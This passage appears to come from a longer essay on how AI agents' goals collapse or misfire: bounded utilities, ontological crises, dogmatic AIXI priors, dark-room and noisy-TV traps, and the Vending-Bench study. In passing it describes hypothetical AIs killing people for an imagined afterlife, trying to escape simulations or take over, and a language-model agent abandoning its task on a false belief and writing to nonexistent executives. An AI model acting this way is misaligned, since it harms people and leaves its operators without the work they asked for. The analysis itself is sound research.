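With a bounded utility function, the average always exists and the order of addition doesn't matter. For example, the robot's utility could be *N*/(*N* + 100), where *N* is the number of parcels delivered anywhere in the universe. This starts at 0 and rises towards 1 but never exceeds it. A 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of a delivery of any size can then add at most 1/10¹⁰⁰ to the average, so it no longer outweighs a day's work.

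Limiting the robot's utility also makes the argument about small doubts work again. Suppose the robot is 99% sure that the universe contains infinitely many parcels, in which case its utility is 1 whatever it does. In the other 1% of cases, the only deliveries are its own, so delivering 17 parcels is worth 17/117, or about 0.145, and delivering 2 is worth 2/102, or about 0.020. The expected utilities are 0.99145 and 0.99020, so the robot delivers 17. All its actions would look equally good only if it were certain that the universe was infinite.

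But if the universe already contains a million parcels, 15 more raise the robot's utility by only about 0.0000000015. Even a tiny penalty for effort would then keep it on its dock. A limit on the robot's own daily count would avoid this, but it would also make the robot indifferent to everybody else's parcels.

Christiano's problem also remains, because AIXI's rewards were bounded from the start. The strange models determine AIXI's behaviour, even with ordinary rewards, because they are so much shorter than the sensible one.

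A limit also doesn't ensure that there is a best plan. The agent that always gained by waiting one more step to press its button had no best plan, even though its rewards were between 0 and 1. Wyeth and Hutter show that a best plan does exist if utility is continuous, which means that two histories have nearly the same utility if they are identical for long enough. The button breaks this condition because pressing it after a million steps is worth almost 1 and never pressing it is worth 0, although the two histories are identical for the first million steps. A discount solves the problem because it makes the utility function continuous.

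### Goals that are out of reach

An agent may also discover that its goal is impossible. Turchin and Denkenberger give the example of an AI that has to make people immortal but learns that the universe will end. If only living forever counts, every action scores zero.

As with the void count, this happens only if the AI is certain. If it gives a one-in-a-billion chance to some undiscovered physics that would let people survive the end of the universe, and it loses nothing by trying, it will devote everything to that chance. It may neglect ordinary medicine except where that helps keep its researchers alive. People might find this AI more dangerous than one that gave up, since it would try to use every available resource for a project that will almost certainly fail.

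A small penalty for effort reverses the result. If success is worth 1,000, the chance of success is 1 in 100,000 and trying carries a penalty of 1, then the expected value of trying is 0.01 − 1 = −0.99, and the AI does nothing. So the same goal can make an agent frantic or idle, depending on the size of a penalty that its designers may never have thought about.

Goals that demand a perfect record can become impossible during ordinary work. If a robot cares only about never missing a parcel, nothing it does after a single miss can achieve its goal. It might keep working in case its memory of the miss is wrong, or stop to save its battery. Designers can avoid this by giving credit for partial success. A robot that values each delivery still has a reason to make the next one after a miss, and an AI that values each extra year of healthy life can still help people live longer in good health even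 if nobody can live for ever.

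## Goals that refer to things that do not exist

An agent may learn that the world does not contain the things its goal is about. This is a different problem from learning that its goal is impossible. An AI that has to make people immortal may learn that this is impossible, but it still knows what immortality would be.

An agent's ontology is the set of things and properties in its model of the world. An agent faces an ontological crisis when it adopts a new ontology that lacks the things or properties its goal refers to. It cannot plan until something determines what the goal now means.

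*Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (Pärnpuu, 2016) gives the example of a devout Christian who goes to church, helps the poor and chooses her occupation according to the Bible. If she stops believing in God, she loses her basis for all three. She may still want to help the poor, but on the basis of a theory of the common good.

In *Ontological Crisis in Humans*, Wei Dai (2012) doubted that loss of faith is a severe case of such a crisis, because the former believer's world still contains herself, other people and ordinary objects. A commenter pointed out that losing faith could still change a lot for someone who had always put God first. Any small chance of displeasing God would have outweighed everything else, so her other preferences had hardly ever affected her choices. Once she stopped believing, those preferences would decide all her choices.

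*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent that has to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it calculates from the movement of atoms. If quantum physics replaces its classical model, the new model may not include atoms at all, in which case the agent can't evaluate its utility function. Dai imagined a household robot that collects spare change until a prankster replaces its model of everyday objects with particle physics. Its utility function is written for objects with shapes and colours, so the program crashes when it receives particles instead.

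AIXI avoids this kind of crisis because its goal concerns only the rewards it receives, and it will keep receiving inputs whatever the laws of physics turn out to be. But de Blanc considered this unsatisfactory because such an agent may manipulate its rewards.

### Translating a goal into a new model

De Blanc proposed a way to carry a utility function from an old model to a new one. Each model has a finite number of states, which the agent cannot see directly. The model gives the probability that an action will lead from one state to another, and the probability of each sensor reading in each state. Both models have the same actions and sensors. The method works as follows:

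1. Choose a map, φ, from new states to old ones. It may divide a new state between several old ones, such as 50% each.
2. Choose a second map from old states to new ones.
3. Test the actions. Translate a new state into the old model, predict an action's effect there, and translate the result back. Compare this with what the new model predicts directly, and do the same in the other direction.
4. Test the sensors, by checking that each state gives similar readings to its translation.
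5. Adjust both maps to make the total mismatch as small as possible.
6. Give each new state *s* the average utility of the old states *o* that it maps to:

*U*_new(*s*) = Σ φ(*o* | *s*) × *U*_old(*o*).

The measure of mismatch is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities. If a model gives an event probability 1 and the translated prediction gives it probability *q*, the mismatch is −ln *q*, which is zero when *q* is 1 and grows without limit as *q* approaches 0.

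Suppose the office robot's old model has two places for a parcel, upstairs and the mail room. The robot can carry the parcel up or down, and a tracker on the parcel shows red upstairs and green in the mail room. A parcel is worth 1 in the mail room and 0 upstairs. The robot then learns that the stairs have a landing halfway down, and that each action moves the parcel only one stage. On the landing, the tracker flickers between red and green, with a 50% chance of each reading.

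No map between the two models fits perfectly, because carrying a parcel down from upstairs always takes it to the mail room in the old model but to the landing in the new one. The best map translates the old "mail room" as 66% mail room and 34% landing. The translated prediction therefore gives the landing a 34% chance, compared with 100% in the new model, a mismatch of about 1.07.

The map from new states to old ones determines the utilities. The table also shows what happens if the tracker stays red on the landing.

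| Where the parcel is | Old state, if the tracker flickers | Utility | Old state, if the tracker stays red | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upstairs | Upstairs | 0 | Upstairs | 0 |
| Landing | Half upstairs, half mail room | 0.5 | Upstairs | 0 |
| Mail room | Mail room | 1 | Mail room | 1 |

The mail room scores highest with either tracker, so the robot still has a goal, but the half credit for the landing can change what it does. Suppose that moving the parcel on from the landing has a 40% chance of getting it to the mail room and a 60% chance of sending it back upstairs for good. With the flickering tracker, the robot leaves the parcel on the landing, because the 0.5 credit there is more than the 0.4 it can expect from going on. With the red tracker, it takes the chance. The designers presumably don't care what colour the tracker shows on the landing, but that colour changes what their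 goal means.

De Blanc tested the method on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent thinks the corridor has four squares, then learns it has five. A search program looked for good maps between the two models from ten random starting points. The best result gave a utility of 1 to the right-hand end and 0 to every other square, as most people would expect. The map was less precise in the middle, where translating the new middle square into the old model and back gives the same square only 28% of the time. This did no harm because the goal concerned only the end of the corridor.

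### When there is no good translation

De Blanc called the method ad hoc and said it would take too much computation for large models. One critic added that an agent may not need to search for a map, since the evidence for a new theory usually also shows how it relates to the old one.

The same critic thought the translated goal could be too coarse. Suppose an agent wants to get as far along a line as possible, then learns that each of the ten positions it knows is really ten smaller ones. If the smaller positions all inherit the utility of the larger one, the agent has no reason to go beyond the start of the last group. A map that can divide a new state between several old ones may avoid this problem, but it isn't guaranteed to produce the smooth increase in utility that people would want.

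A more serious objection is to de Blanc's aim of determining the map from the structure of the two models alone. Eliezer Yudkowsky's online article *Ontology identification* argues that redefining a goal can involve a value judgement. Its main example is an AI that has to make as much diamond as possible, with diamond defined as carbon atoms each bound to four others. Once the AI learns about neutrons, it has to decide whether carbon-14 counts, since it forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two more neutrons. People face a similar question about chimpanzees, which have some of a person's mental abilities but not others. We could have a complete description of a chimpanzee's brain and still have to decide how much to care about the animal.

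*Ontological Crises* (2018), a post on the blog Bayesian Investor, points out that writers on the subject usually choose cases where it is fairly obvious what people would want. Success in an easy case, such as a corridor, is therefore weak evidence that a method would handle hard ones.

An agent like AIXI may have nothing to translate, because its hypotheses are programs that predict its inputs, and there is no general rule for finding diamonds inside an arbitrary program. Yudkowsky considers a version that allows only hypotheses in which the world consists of classical atoms, so that a simple rule can count the diamonds.

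When that agent sees evidence of quantum physics, it has to explain the evidence with atoms. Its simplest explanation is that a gigantic computer made of atoms is simulating a quantum world and controlling what the agent's camera shows. The agent then tries to increase the amount of diamond in the imagined world outside the computer, and nobody knows what it would do as a result. An agent that accepted quantum physics but gave every quantum world the same utility would behave the same way, because those worlds would not affect its choices, just as the chance of a void count did not affect the office robot's.

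Pärnpuu describes goals that were never well founded, such as an instruction to find the sister of someone who has no sister. No map can help here, because the agent already understands what a sister is.

More recent work looks for concepts that an agent could keep when its model of the world changes. *Natural Latents* (2025) considers two agents that make the same predictions but explain them with different hidden concepts. It gives conditions under which one agent can be sure that its concepts are a function of the other's, and proves that the result holds approximately when the conditions hold approximately. The paper also cites the success of human language as evidence that different minds often arrive at similar concepts. This is encouraging for a goal about temperature or diamonds, but less helpful for a goal about fairness or personhood unless somebody can show that those concepts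 meet the conditions too.

### Four possible outcomes

An ontological crisis can end in several ways, and only some of them are forms of collapse.

| What happens to the goal | Example | Does useful work stop? | Is there a dangerous change of goal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is translated | Valuing heat becomes valuing the motion of particles | No | Only if the translation is bad |
| It becomes ambiguous | Carbon-14 may or may not count as carbon | Only if the agent waits for an answer that never comes | Yes, if the agent picks a harmful meaning |
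| It becomes empty | The sister does not exist | Yes, if the agent is certain of this | No, though an uncertain agent may search for ever |
| It is replaced | The agent adopts a new goal | The old work stops, but the agent stays active | Yes, if the new goal is harmful |

A bad translation replaces the original goal, and the change may be harder to notice than an openly new goal. If an AI that protects people defines "person" by a feature that some people lack, it may keep working just as hard while neglecting those people. The coin-collecting robot is far less dangerous because its owner can see at once that it has crashed.

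A goal can also become dangerous without changing its meaning if the AI forms a false belief about how to achieve it. Turchin and Denkenberger give the example of a benevolent AI that comes to believe in an afterlife and kills people to send them to paradise.

Designers could tell an agent to ask its programmers about ambiguous cases. This should help with carbon-14, but Yudkowsky points out that the agent also needs a concept of "programmer" that survives the crisis. If it defines programmers as things made of classical atoms, it may conclude there is nobody to ask. In a discussion of *Implications of automated ontology identification*, one participant suggested leaving some cases unresolved, such as whether a diamond is still the same diamond after somebody takes it apart and reassembles it. That is sensible if the agent can avoid those cases.

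### Philosophical landmines

Turchin and Denkenberger use the term "philosophical landmines" for abstract ideas that might make an AI halt, enter an endless loop or become dangerous. Besides infinite value and the end of the universe, their list includes the ideas in this table. The last column shows the kind of agent each idea would affect.

| Idea | Possible result | Agent at risk |
|---|---|---|
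| Its goals are arbitrary | It halts | One that pursues a goal only if it can justify it |
| Its goals contradict each other | It halts | One that has no rule for settling conflicts |
| It cannot prove important facts about its future self | It cannot approve an upgrade | One that demands such a proof before changing its code |
| It probably lives in a simulation inside other simulations | It tries to escape or to please the simulations' owners | One whose goal depends on the outside world or its owners |
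| It has no inner experience, so it may not exist | It doubts its own existence | One that treats inner experience as its only proof of existing |

Most of these ideas depend on an unusual feature of the agent. The robot that counts parcels does not consider whether it exists, and learning that it is in a simulation would not change how many scans it expects from each action. Contradictory goals are a more ordinary problem, but a program can handle them by giving each goal a weight or a priority. An agent that cannot prove that its upgrade is safe may keep its current code and continue working.

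### Does an agent need to justify its goal?

The idea that an AI might find its goals arbitrary comes from David Hume's observation that facts about how the world is do not establish how it ought to be. As an argument that an intelligent AI will stop, it has four premises:

1. No observation can prove that a goal is correct.
2. A goal that nobody can prove correct is arbitrary.
3. An agent that learns that its goal is arbitrary stops being moved by it.
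4. An agent that no longer has a goal halts.

Some philosophers reject the first premise because they believe in moral facts that a sufficiently good reasoner could discover. But the argument has a problem even if Hume was right. The second premise is harmless if "arbitrary" means only that another agent could have a different goal without being mistaken about the facts.

The argument depends mostly on its third premise, which is false for an ordinary maximiser. The office robot delivers parcels because its program predicts a higher count from delivering than from waiting, and reading Hume does not change that prediction. The program has no step for checking whether parcels deserve to be counted, so deciding that they don't would not change what the robot does. On Hume's view, no fact shows that the robot ought to deliver parcels, but no fact shows that it ought to stand still either.

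The premise can be true of an agent built to care about justification. Suppose designers tell a robot to do whatever is objectively right, and it concludes that nothing is. Its goal is then as empty as the search for the sister. Turchin and Denkenberger think that halting is especially likely in AIs that can modify their goals. They mention coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal for an AI to do what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Such an AI must examine the reasons for its goals, so it could reach a point where it finds no further reasons. But it could work out what people would want without proving that they are right to want it.

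Even the robot that looks for objective morality has a reason to act unless it is certain that none exists, so a little doubt could keep it searching for as long as it exists. The fourth premise is also weak, because an agent whose objective scores every outcome the same does not necessarily halt.

Dai takes nihilism more seriously as a possibility for people. Many people dislike moral arbitrariness, so they would accept a translation of their values into physics only if it followed from some principle. But evolution assembled our ordinary picture of the world piece by piece, so there may be no principled way to translate it, in which case no translation would be acceptable to them. A commenter replied that there are more likely to be too many solutions than none, because many translations would fit the way we already behave. Both could be right, since there might be many possible translations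 and no principle for choosing between them.

People's own accounts fit neither extreme. Another commenter on Dai's essay described being depressed for two weeks after they stopped believing that the universe had a meaning. They recovered after realising that people care about things because of how people are made, and that this was enough. One such story proves little, but it shows that someone can accept the first two premises and go on acting.

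Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* argues that we should by default keep valuing things after learning what they are made of. Suppose people valued warmth for its own sake and then discovered that heat is the disordered motion of particles. They could despair because the universe contains no fundamental heat, or they could conclude that moving particles are heat and that warm water is still warm. Saying "there is really no such thing as heat" adds an assumption to the physics, that only fundamental heat could be worth having.

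Arbital accepts that consistency alone cannot settle what the agent should do, because an agent that stops caring about heat is as consistent as one that translates its concern. Some rescues are also harder than others. If people had valued the heat of a fire and the heat of chilli peppers as one thing, they would have to decide whether to keep valuing both.

### Keeping the old picture for judging value

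An agent might avoid the problem by using new physics for its predictions and its old concepts for its goals. Dai thinks people already do this. We use physics formulas when they help, but we never work out which movements of particles count as pain before helping someone in pain.

Tegmark (2014) takes a more demanding view in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that if everything is an arrangement of particles, safe AI may require rigorous answers about what "life" and "meaning" are in such an arrangement, and how we ought to rearrange the particles. Abram Demski's *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* rejects the underlying assumption that a rational agent's preferences must assign a number to every possible physical configuration of the universe. In Demski's alternative, an agent can judge events directly, so the office robot could value a delivered parcel without specifying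 which arrangements of particles contain one.

Keeping the old concepts works only while they still fit the situations an agent meets. Dai doubts that human concepts would cope with a future in which people have thousands of copies or merge into group minds. Yudkowsky proposes giving a machine a map with several levels, so that it thinks about wings when it designs an aeroplane and about atoms when it does chemistry. He wrote that nobody had yet worked out how to do probability theory with such a map. He also expects trouble well before an AI makes new discoveries in physics, because a learning system may find a more efficient way to represent diamonds, and its goal would then have to be translated into the new representation.

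Even an agent without an explicit model of the world may face these problems. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that if an agent is good enough at a wide range of goals with several steps, its choices reveal a model of its environment. For example, suppose the agent can bet that an action will have a certain effect at most *k* times in ten, or that it will have that effect more often. If the agent changes its bet when *k* is about seven, it is acting as if the chance were roughly 70%. However, the proof takes the list of possible states as given, so it does not show which concepts the agent itself uses, or whether its goals would survive a change in them.

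### Must a scientific mind have changeable goals?

Gillis (2016), in *The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises*, argues that an AI with a fixed goal could not make radical discoveries, because these cause ontological crises that a mind survives only if its values can shift. People survive these crises because their brains hold many loosely connected perspectives, which respond to a new idea in different ways and then merge again. An AI devoted to paperclips would therefore get stuck or drift towards some other goal before it was clever enough to take over the world.

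Gillis infers too quickly that an agent will change its values when it changes its model of the world. The agent in the corridor changed its model and kept its goal, and an AI can learn that steel consists of quantum fields and still recognize paperclips. Some goals are more fragile, but Gillis would have to show that every fixed goal breaks before an AI reaches advanced science. People are also only one example of a mind that can do science, and other minds may cope differently.

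Gillis accepts that many dangerous AIs would remain. Even if the argument is right, the result is an AI whose eventual goal nobody can predict, which is no safer for people than a paperclip maximiser. Pärnpuu adds that an AI whose goals change freely must still be able to carry its current goal from one model to the next, or its actions would stop making sense from moment to moment.

Some working systems already revise their goals and their ontology together. *OPINE-World* (2026) describes an agent for ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar games. The agent knows which actions are available but not what they do, what kinds of objects exist or how to win. It writes down guesses about all three, turns some into programs, and either plans with them or explores to learn more. When its list of objects turns out to be wrong, it can rewrite both the list and its guess about the goal.

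This agent can test its guess about the goal by playing, because each game has a fixed way of winning. The diamond-maker, by contrast, could not find out by experiment whether carbon-14 ought to count.

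## Agents that settle into one behaviour and stay there

The agent that plays ARC-AGI-3 can correct its wrong guesses because it keeps trying things. An agent that expects nothing good from trying something new doesn't try it, so it never gets the evidence that would correct that expectation. It may keep acting forever without doing anything useful, even though its software has no fault.

### A robot that dares not leave its dock

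Suppose the office robot's daily reward is the number of parcels registered divided by 20. Delivering earns an average of 0.85, and waiting on the dock earns 0.1. But the robot gives some probability, *h*, to a second theory, in which waiting also earns 0.1 but leaving the dock even once cuts its reward to 0 forever. The expected daily reward from delivering is then 0.85 × (1 − *h*). This is less than 0.1 if *h* is above about 88%, in which case the robot stays on its dock.

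Like the agent that never jumped off the cliff, the robot learns nothing about the action it avoids. Both theories predict 0.1 a day on the dock, so *h* is unchanged after a thousand days there.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proved that AIXI can get stuck in the same way. AIXI's prior, the probabilities it starts with, depends on the programming language used to measure the length of its programs, since a program that is short in one language may be long in another. For any fixed computable policy, Leike and Hutter constructed a "dogmatic prior", under which departing from that policy looks disastrous. This prior still gives every computable environment some probability, as AIXI's definition requires.

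The construction adds one environment to AIXI's usual mixture. This environment behaves exactly as the usual mixture predicts until AIXI departs from the fixed policy, and then gives it the lowest reward, 0, forever. AIXI assigns probability 1/(1 + ε) to the punishing environment and ε/(1 + ε) to the usual mixture, where ε is a small number, and these probabilities don't change as long as AIXI follows the policy. Since no reward exceeds 1, the expected reward for departing is at most ε/(1 + ε) per step on average.

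If ε is 0.01, AIXI is 99.01% sure of the punishment, and departing from the policy is worth at most 0.0099, even if the usual mixture predicts a perfect reward. AIXI therefore follows the policy as long as it expects the policy to earn more than 0.01 per step. With this prior, the office robot would value delivering at 0.0099 × 0.85, or about 0.008, so it would stay on the dock for a reward of 0.1.

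The fixed policy can be very poor. If it correctly predicts only every third bit of a sequence, it earns an average of 1/3 per step, and AIXI keeps following it even though guessing at random would earn an average of 1/2. The result also weakens the claim that AIXI is optimal. AIXI earns the most reward on average only when environments are weighted by its own prior, and Leike and Hutter show that for some priors an agent that does nothing scores almost as well as any agent can.

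They also constructed a prior that gives every plan the same expected reward. Suppose AIXI lives for 100 steps and has two possible actions. In the new language, every program begins with 100 bits, one for each step, that determine whether the program swaps the two actions. All strings of 100 bits are equally likely, so both actions always lead to the same expected reward. This construction fails if AIXI lives for more than 100 steps.

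### Is such a prior too contrived to matter?

Leike and Hutter call these languages unnatural, and nobody would choose one by accident. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) explains that predictions based on different languages converge as data come in, so the choice of language hardly matters in the long run for a passive observer, such as a weather forecaster who sees tomorrow's weather whatever the forecast was. The choice can still matter for AIXI, because it sees only the results of its own actions.

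Genewein and colleagues argue that AIXI's prior follows from first principles, and point out that AIXI naturally stops exploring once it is certain enough about its environment. But those principles favour short programs without determining which programming language to write them in, and an agent with a dogmatic prior is already certain about its environment before exploring it.

Excluding the bad languages is hard because nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to weight languages by how easily they simulate one another, but no stable set of weights exists. Designers could instead require short translations to and from some ordinary language, but this may not exclude the dogmatic language. With ε at 0.01, running an ordinary program in the dogmatic language takes only 7 extra bits. The translation in the other direction is longer, but much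 of its length depends on how complicated the fixed policy is, and "wait on the dock" is very simple. The designers would also have to choose the ordinary language.

The proof shows that a prior can cover every computable environment and still be useless for choosing actions, but not that a common programming language would produce such a prior. A milder failure to explore does not require a contrived prior. According to *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011), Laurent Orseau proved that no agent reasoning from a fixed prior can eventually match the best policy, even on average over time, in every computable environment.

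For example, suppose the robot's usual route earns 0.6 a day. The robot assigns a new lift a 20% chance of earning 1 a day and an 80% chance of earning nothing, and one day's trial would show which is true. If the robot discounts each day's delay by a factor γ, trying the lift is worth a weighted average of 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6γ per day. When γ is 0.9, this is 0.632, which is more than 0.6, so the robot tries the lift. But when γ is 0.8 it is only 0.584, so the robot never tries the lift, even if it would have earned 1 every day.

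Designers can make an agent explore more than its own calculations recommend, for example by using Thompson sampling, which *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* mentions as a remedy for dogmatic priors. The agent picks a theory at random, weighted by the probability it assigns to each, and acts for a while as if that theory were true. With ε at 0.01, it would pick from the usual mixture about once in 100 draws, and could then leave its dock and find that nothing terrible happens.

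Sometimes, though, the punishment the agent expects is real. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) proves, under an assumption about the environment's difficulty, that an agent guaranteed to become optimal in the long run must keep trying everything, so it ends up destroyed unless it first loses the ability to destroy itself. Leike and Hutter likewise warn that an exploring version of AIXI has to take actions it considers very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

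Exploring under supervision may be safer. The agent in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) explores by handing control to a mentor. Over *T* steps, the expected number of exploratory steps grows no faster than *T*^(2/3) log *T*, so their share shrinks towards zero. The agent's performance guarantee is still weaker when its prior gives little weight to the true environment.

### The dark room

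An objective can also keep an agent in one state. According to the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle, living things act to keep their surprise low, where surprise measures how improbable an observation is under the agent's model. An observation with probability *p* carries −log₂ *p* bits of surprise, so one with a probability of 1/8 carries 3 bits. A dark, silent room offers nothing unexpected, so an agent that minimises surprise should apparently find one and stay there.

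*Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses this puzzle as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. Friston, the physicist, answers that surprise depends on the agent's model as well as on the room. Suppose a street has eight equally common sights. One animal's model gives darkness a probability of 99% and another's gives it 0.1%, and each divides the remaining probability evenly among the eight sights.

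| How to measure surprise | Dark room | Street |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of the input alone, without a model | 0 bits | 3 bits |
| Model that expects darkness | 0.01 bits | 9.6 bits |
| Model that expects the street | 10 bits | 3 bits |

An animal that expects the street leaves a dark room as soon as it can. One that expects darkness stays, and Friston points out that such animals exist, in caves. On this account, evolution gives each species expectations that suit the place where it lives. Those expectations have to resist evidence, because if enough hours in the dark taught the first animal to expect darkness, it would no longer have a reason to leave.

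This reply means accepting that the instruction to minimise surprise does not determine what an agent will do. In the conversation, Thornton objects that if agents can have any expectations whatever, the theory is true by definition, and if they have none, it predicts that they will stay in a dark room. Thornton imagines several camera robots at a football match, all minimising surprise. One finds blobs of colour unsurprising, so it does nothing once it sees one. Another expects texture everywhere and wanders the stadium until it finds a tartan flag. Friston and colleagues do not settle the dispute, though Friston accepts that part of the argument is circular and compares it to the idea that fit animals are the ones that survive.

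Sun and Firestone argue in *The Dark Room Problem* (2020) that Friston's reply is false if people do not actually predict that they will leave dark rooms. And if the theory can add such a prediction to account for anything people do, it explains nothing. Appealing to hunger does not solve the problem either, because someone lying in the dark can predict that they will get hungrier.

Defenders gave two answers. *Curious Inferences* (Seth, Millidge and colleagues, 2020) argued that exploring reduces prediction errors in the long term, so an agent that looks far enough ahead will leave the room. *Controlled Optimism* (Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark) argued that some predictions about the body's needs are innate and heavily weighted, so agents act to make them come true.

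In reply, Sun and Firestone, in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, imagined a dark room with a drip and a thermostat that meet every bodily need, and doubted that anyone would stay. They also argued that optimistic predictions are really desires. Someone who predicts that they will drink too much tonight may ask friends to stop them, but an agent that acts to make its predictions come true would drink more.

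This concession matters less for designing agents than for explaining the human mind. A robot with a fixed expectation of registering 17 parcels a day would find a day on the dock surprising, so it would have a reason to go out. But that expectation would be a goal its designers had given it in the form of a prediction, and the robot could also fulfil it by scanning an old label 17 times.

### The curious agent and the television

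A curious agent can fail by settling in front of something it can never predict. Designers add curiosity because rewards are often too rare to learn from. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) used a maze of nine rooms with a reward only for reaching the room farthest from the start. Agents that received only this reward never found the room, but those that also earned a bonus for observations they failed to predict usually learned to reach it every time.

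Burda and colleagues then added a television to the maze and gave the agents an action that changed the channel at random. This slowed learning drastically, although with enough training the agents sometimes still learned to reach the goal consistently. The researchers had not seen the problem in their video game experiments and built this maze to demonstrate it.

A bonus for surprise can trap an agent in front of random noise, because the noise never becomes predictable. Suppose the bonus equals the agent's surprise in bits, and a new corridor gives 8 bits on the first visit and half as much on each later one. Ten visits give just under 16 bits in total. A television that switches at random between 32 equally likely channels gives 5 bits for every change of channel, or 50 bits for ten changes, even if the agent knows the exact odds. From the second visit to the corridor onwards, a change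 of channel gives a larger bonus than another visit.

*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces the noisy TV problem to work from 1991 in which Schmidhuber also proposed the first remedy, rewarding an agent for reducing its prediction errors over time. A later method counted only errors about things the agent could affect, but it failed when the agent could change the channel with a remote control.

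In another method, random network distillation, the agent learns to imitate the output of a fixed, randomly chosen neural network instead of predicting what happens next. It gets a bonus for observations where its imitation is still poor. The fixed network always gives the same output for the same picture, but a television that keeps showing new pictures can keep the imitation poor. *Beyond Surprise* (2023) found that an agent using this method still got its highest bonuses from the television.

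In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) returned to the idea of rewarding progress. Their agent has one network that predicts the next observation and another that estimates how large the first network's error would have been before its latest update. The bonus is the estimated old error minus the new error. A random channel produces similarly large errors before and after the update, so the bonus is close to zero.

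One experiment tested several methods in a simulation of a car in a valley, where one action froze the car and replaced its readings with random numbers. For five of these methods, the table shows how much of the car's range of positions and speeds each one explored.

| What earns the bonus | Without noise | With noise | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12.4% |
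| Disagreement between several models | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33.1% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% | 38.5% |
| Error minus estimated noise | 33.0% | 13.2% | 60.0% |
| Error in things the agent can affect | 90.9% | 12.8% | 85.9% |

Noise reduced exploration the least in the method that rewards progress, but two of the other methods in the table explored more without noise. The progress method's lead over the second row under noise is also uncertain, because each method had only five runs and the results varied widely.

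An agent with a definite goal may be less easily distracted. In *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025), an agent using random network distillation spent roughly two to four times as long in the television's room as an agent trained to reach a goal, even after it had found the goal. But the television cut the random network distillation agent's success rate by only about 11%, compared with 8% for the goal-trained agent.

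Some researchers have tried to combine curiosity with a preference for predictable surroundings, so that each corrects the other. *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes two earlier systems that switched between the two aims on a fixed schedule, and argues for letting the agent adapt instead.

### Always one more step

The agent that never presses its button knows what every action would bring, so a lack of exploration is not what holds it back. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, had already described this case. Since pressing at step *t* gives 1 − 1/*t*, waiting one more step adds

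1/*t* − 1/(*t* + 1) = 1/(*t*(*t* + 1)).

This is 1/6 at step 2 and 1/110 at step 10, and it never reaches zero.

With a deadline at step *m*, the agent presses at step *m*. With a discount factor γ, the agent keeps waiting while γ × *t*/(*t* + 1) is greater than (*t* − 1)/*t*, which simplifies to *t*² < 1/(1 − γ), and presses as soon as this is no longer true.

| How the agent treats the future | When it presses | Reward |
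|---|---|---|
| No deadline or discount | Never | 0 |
| Deadline at step 10 | Step 10 | 0.9 |
| Deadline at step 100 | Step 100 | 0.99 |
| γ = 0.9 | Step 4 | 0.75 |
| γ = 0.99 | Step 10 or 11, equally good | About 0.9 |
| γ = 0.999 | Step 32 | 0.97 |
| It always considers only this step and the next | Never | 0 |

The agent in the last row has a deadline that moves. At every step it plans to press at the next step, so it never presses.

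Discounting solves the problem but makes the agent shortsighted. Hutter estimates that an agent with a γ of 0.95 cannot plan more than about 10 to 20 steps ahead, and any fixed horizon is too short for some task. The robot that never tried the new lift had a γ of 0.8. Raising γ towards 1 makes an agent more patient, but *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* warns that in the limit this brings back the problems of an agent without a discount.

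Hutter instead proposes letting the agent become more farsighted as it ages. If the reward at step *t* has a weight of 1/*t*², the agent looks ahead about as many steps as it has already taken. It presses the button at step 2, for a reward of 0.5. When it faces the same options repeatedly, it eventually learns to choose as well as an agent that knew the best option from the start.

### What the agent has to discover

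An agent with a dogmatic prior is stuck from the first step, without having to discover anything. This is not strictly collapse, because the agent never had a useful behaviour to lose. The same is true of an agent whose prior gives every plan the same value. An agent whose objective has no discount or deadline can postpone acting forever, but only if waiting longer is always better and the agent knows it. A surprise-minimising agent's objective can trap it once it finds a quiet room, and a curious agent's objective can trap it once it finds a source of noise.

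These differences affect what testing can reveal. If a dogmatic prior favours waiting, the robot stays on its dock and its owners notice on the first morning. If the prior favours a reasonable delivery route, they may notice nothing until a much better route opens and the robot ignores it. A curious robot could pass every test in an office without a television, then stop in the first corridor that has one.

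## Language-model agents that quit or break down

Language-model agents can also pass short tests and then stop partway through a longer job. An idealised agent like AIXI stops only when stopping is its best option or makes no difference. A language model may stop because it misread its situation, learned in training to hand in work early, or lost track of what it was doing. Researchers usually have to infer its beliefs from what it writes and does, so it can be hard to tell whether a belief made it stop.

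### The vending machine business

In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) gave language models a simulated vending machine to run. Each agent started with $500 and paid a daily fee of $2. It looked for wholesalers with a search engine and ordered goods by email, and another model wrote the wholesalers' replies. A second agent did the physical work, such as filling the machine and collecting cash. If the main agent replied without using a tool, it received an automatic message to continue. A run ended after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent could not pay the fee for ten days in a row. Each model had five runs, each scored by the agent's final net worth, including unsold goods.

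Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average of $2,218. The one person who tried the task made $844. But Sonnet's results varied widely, and in its worst run it sold nothing.

Its shortest run lasted about 18 simulated days. The agent mistakenly thought the goods it had ordered had arrived, so its attempts to fill the machine failed. It also misread the rules and believed the business would fail after ten days without a sale. It searched for a support team that did not exist, wrote to an imaginary executive team, and then announced it was closing the business.

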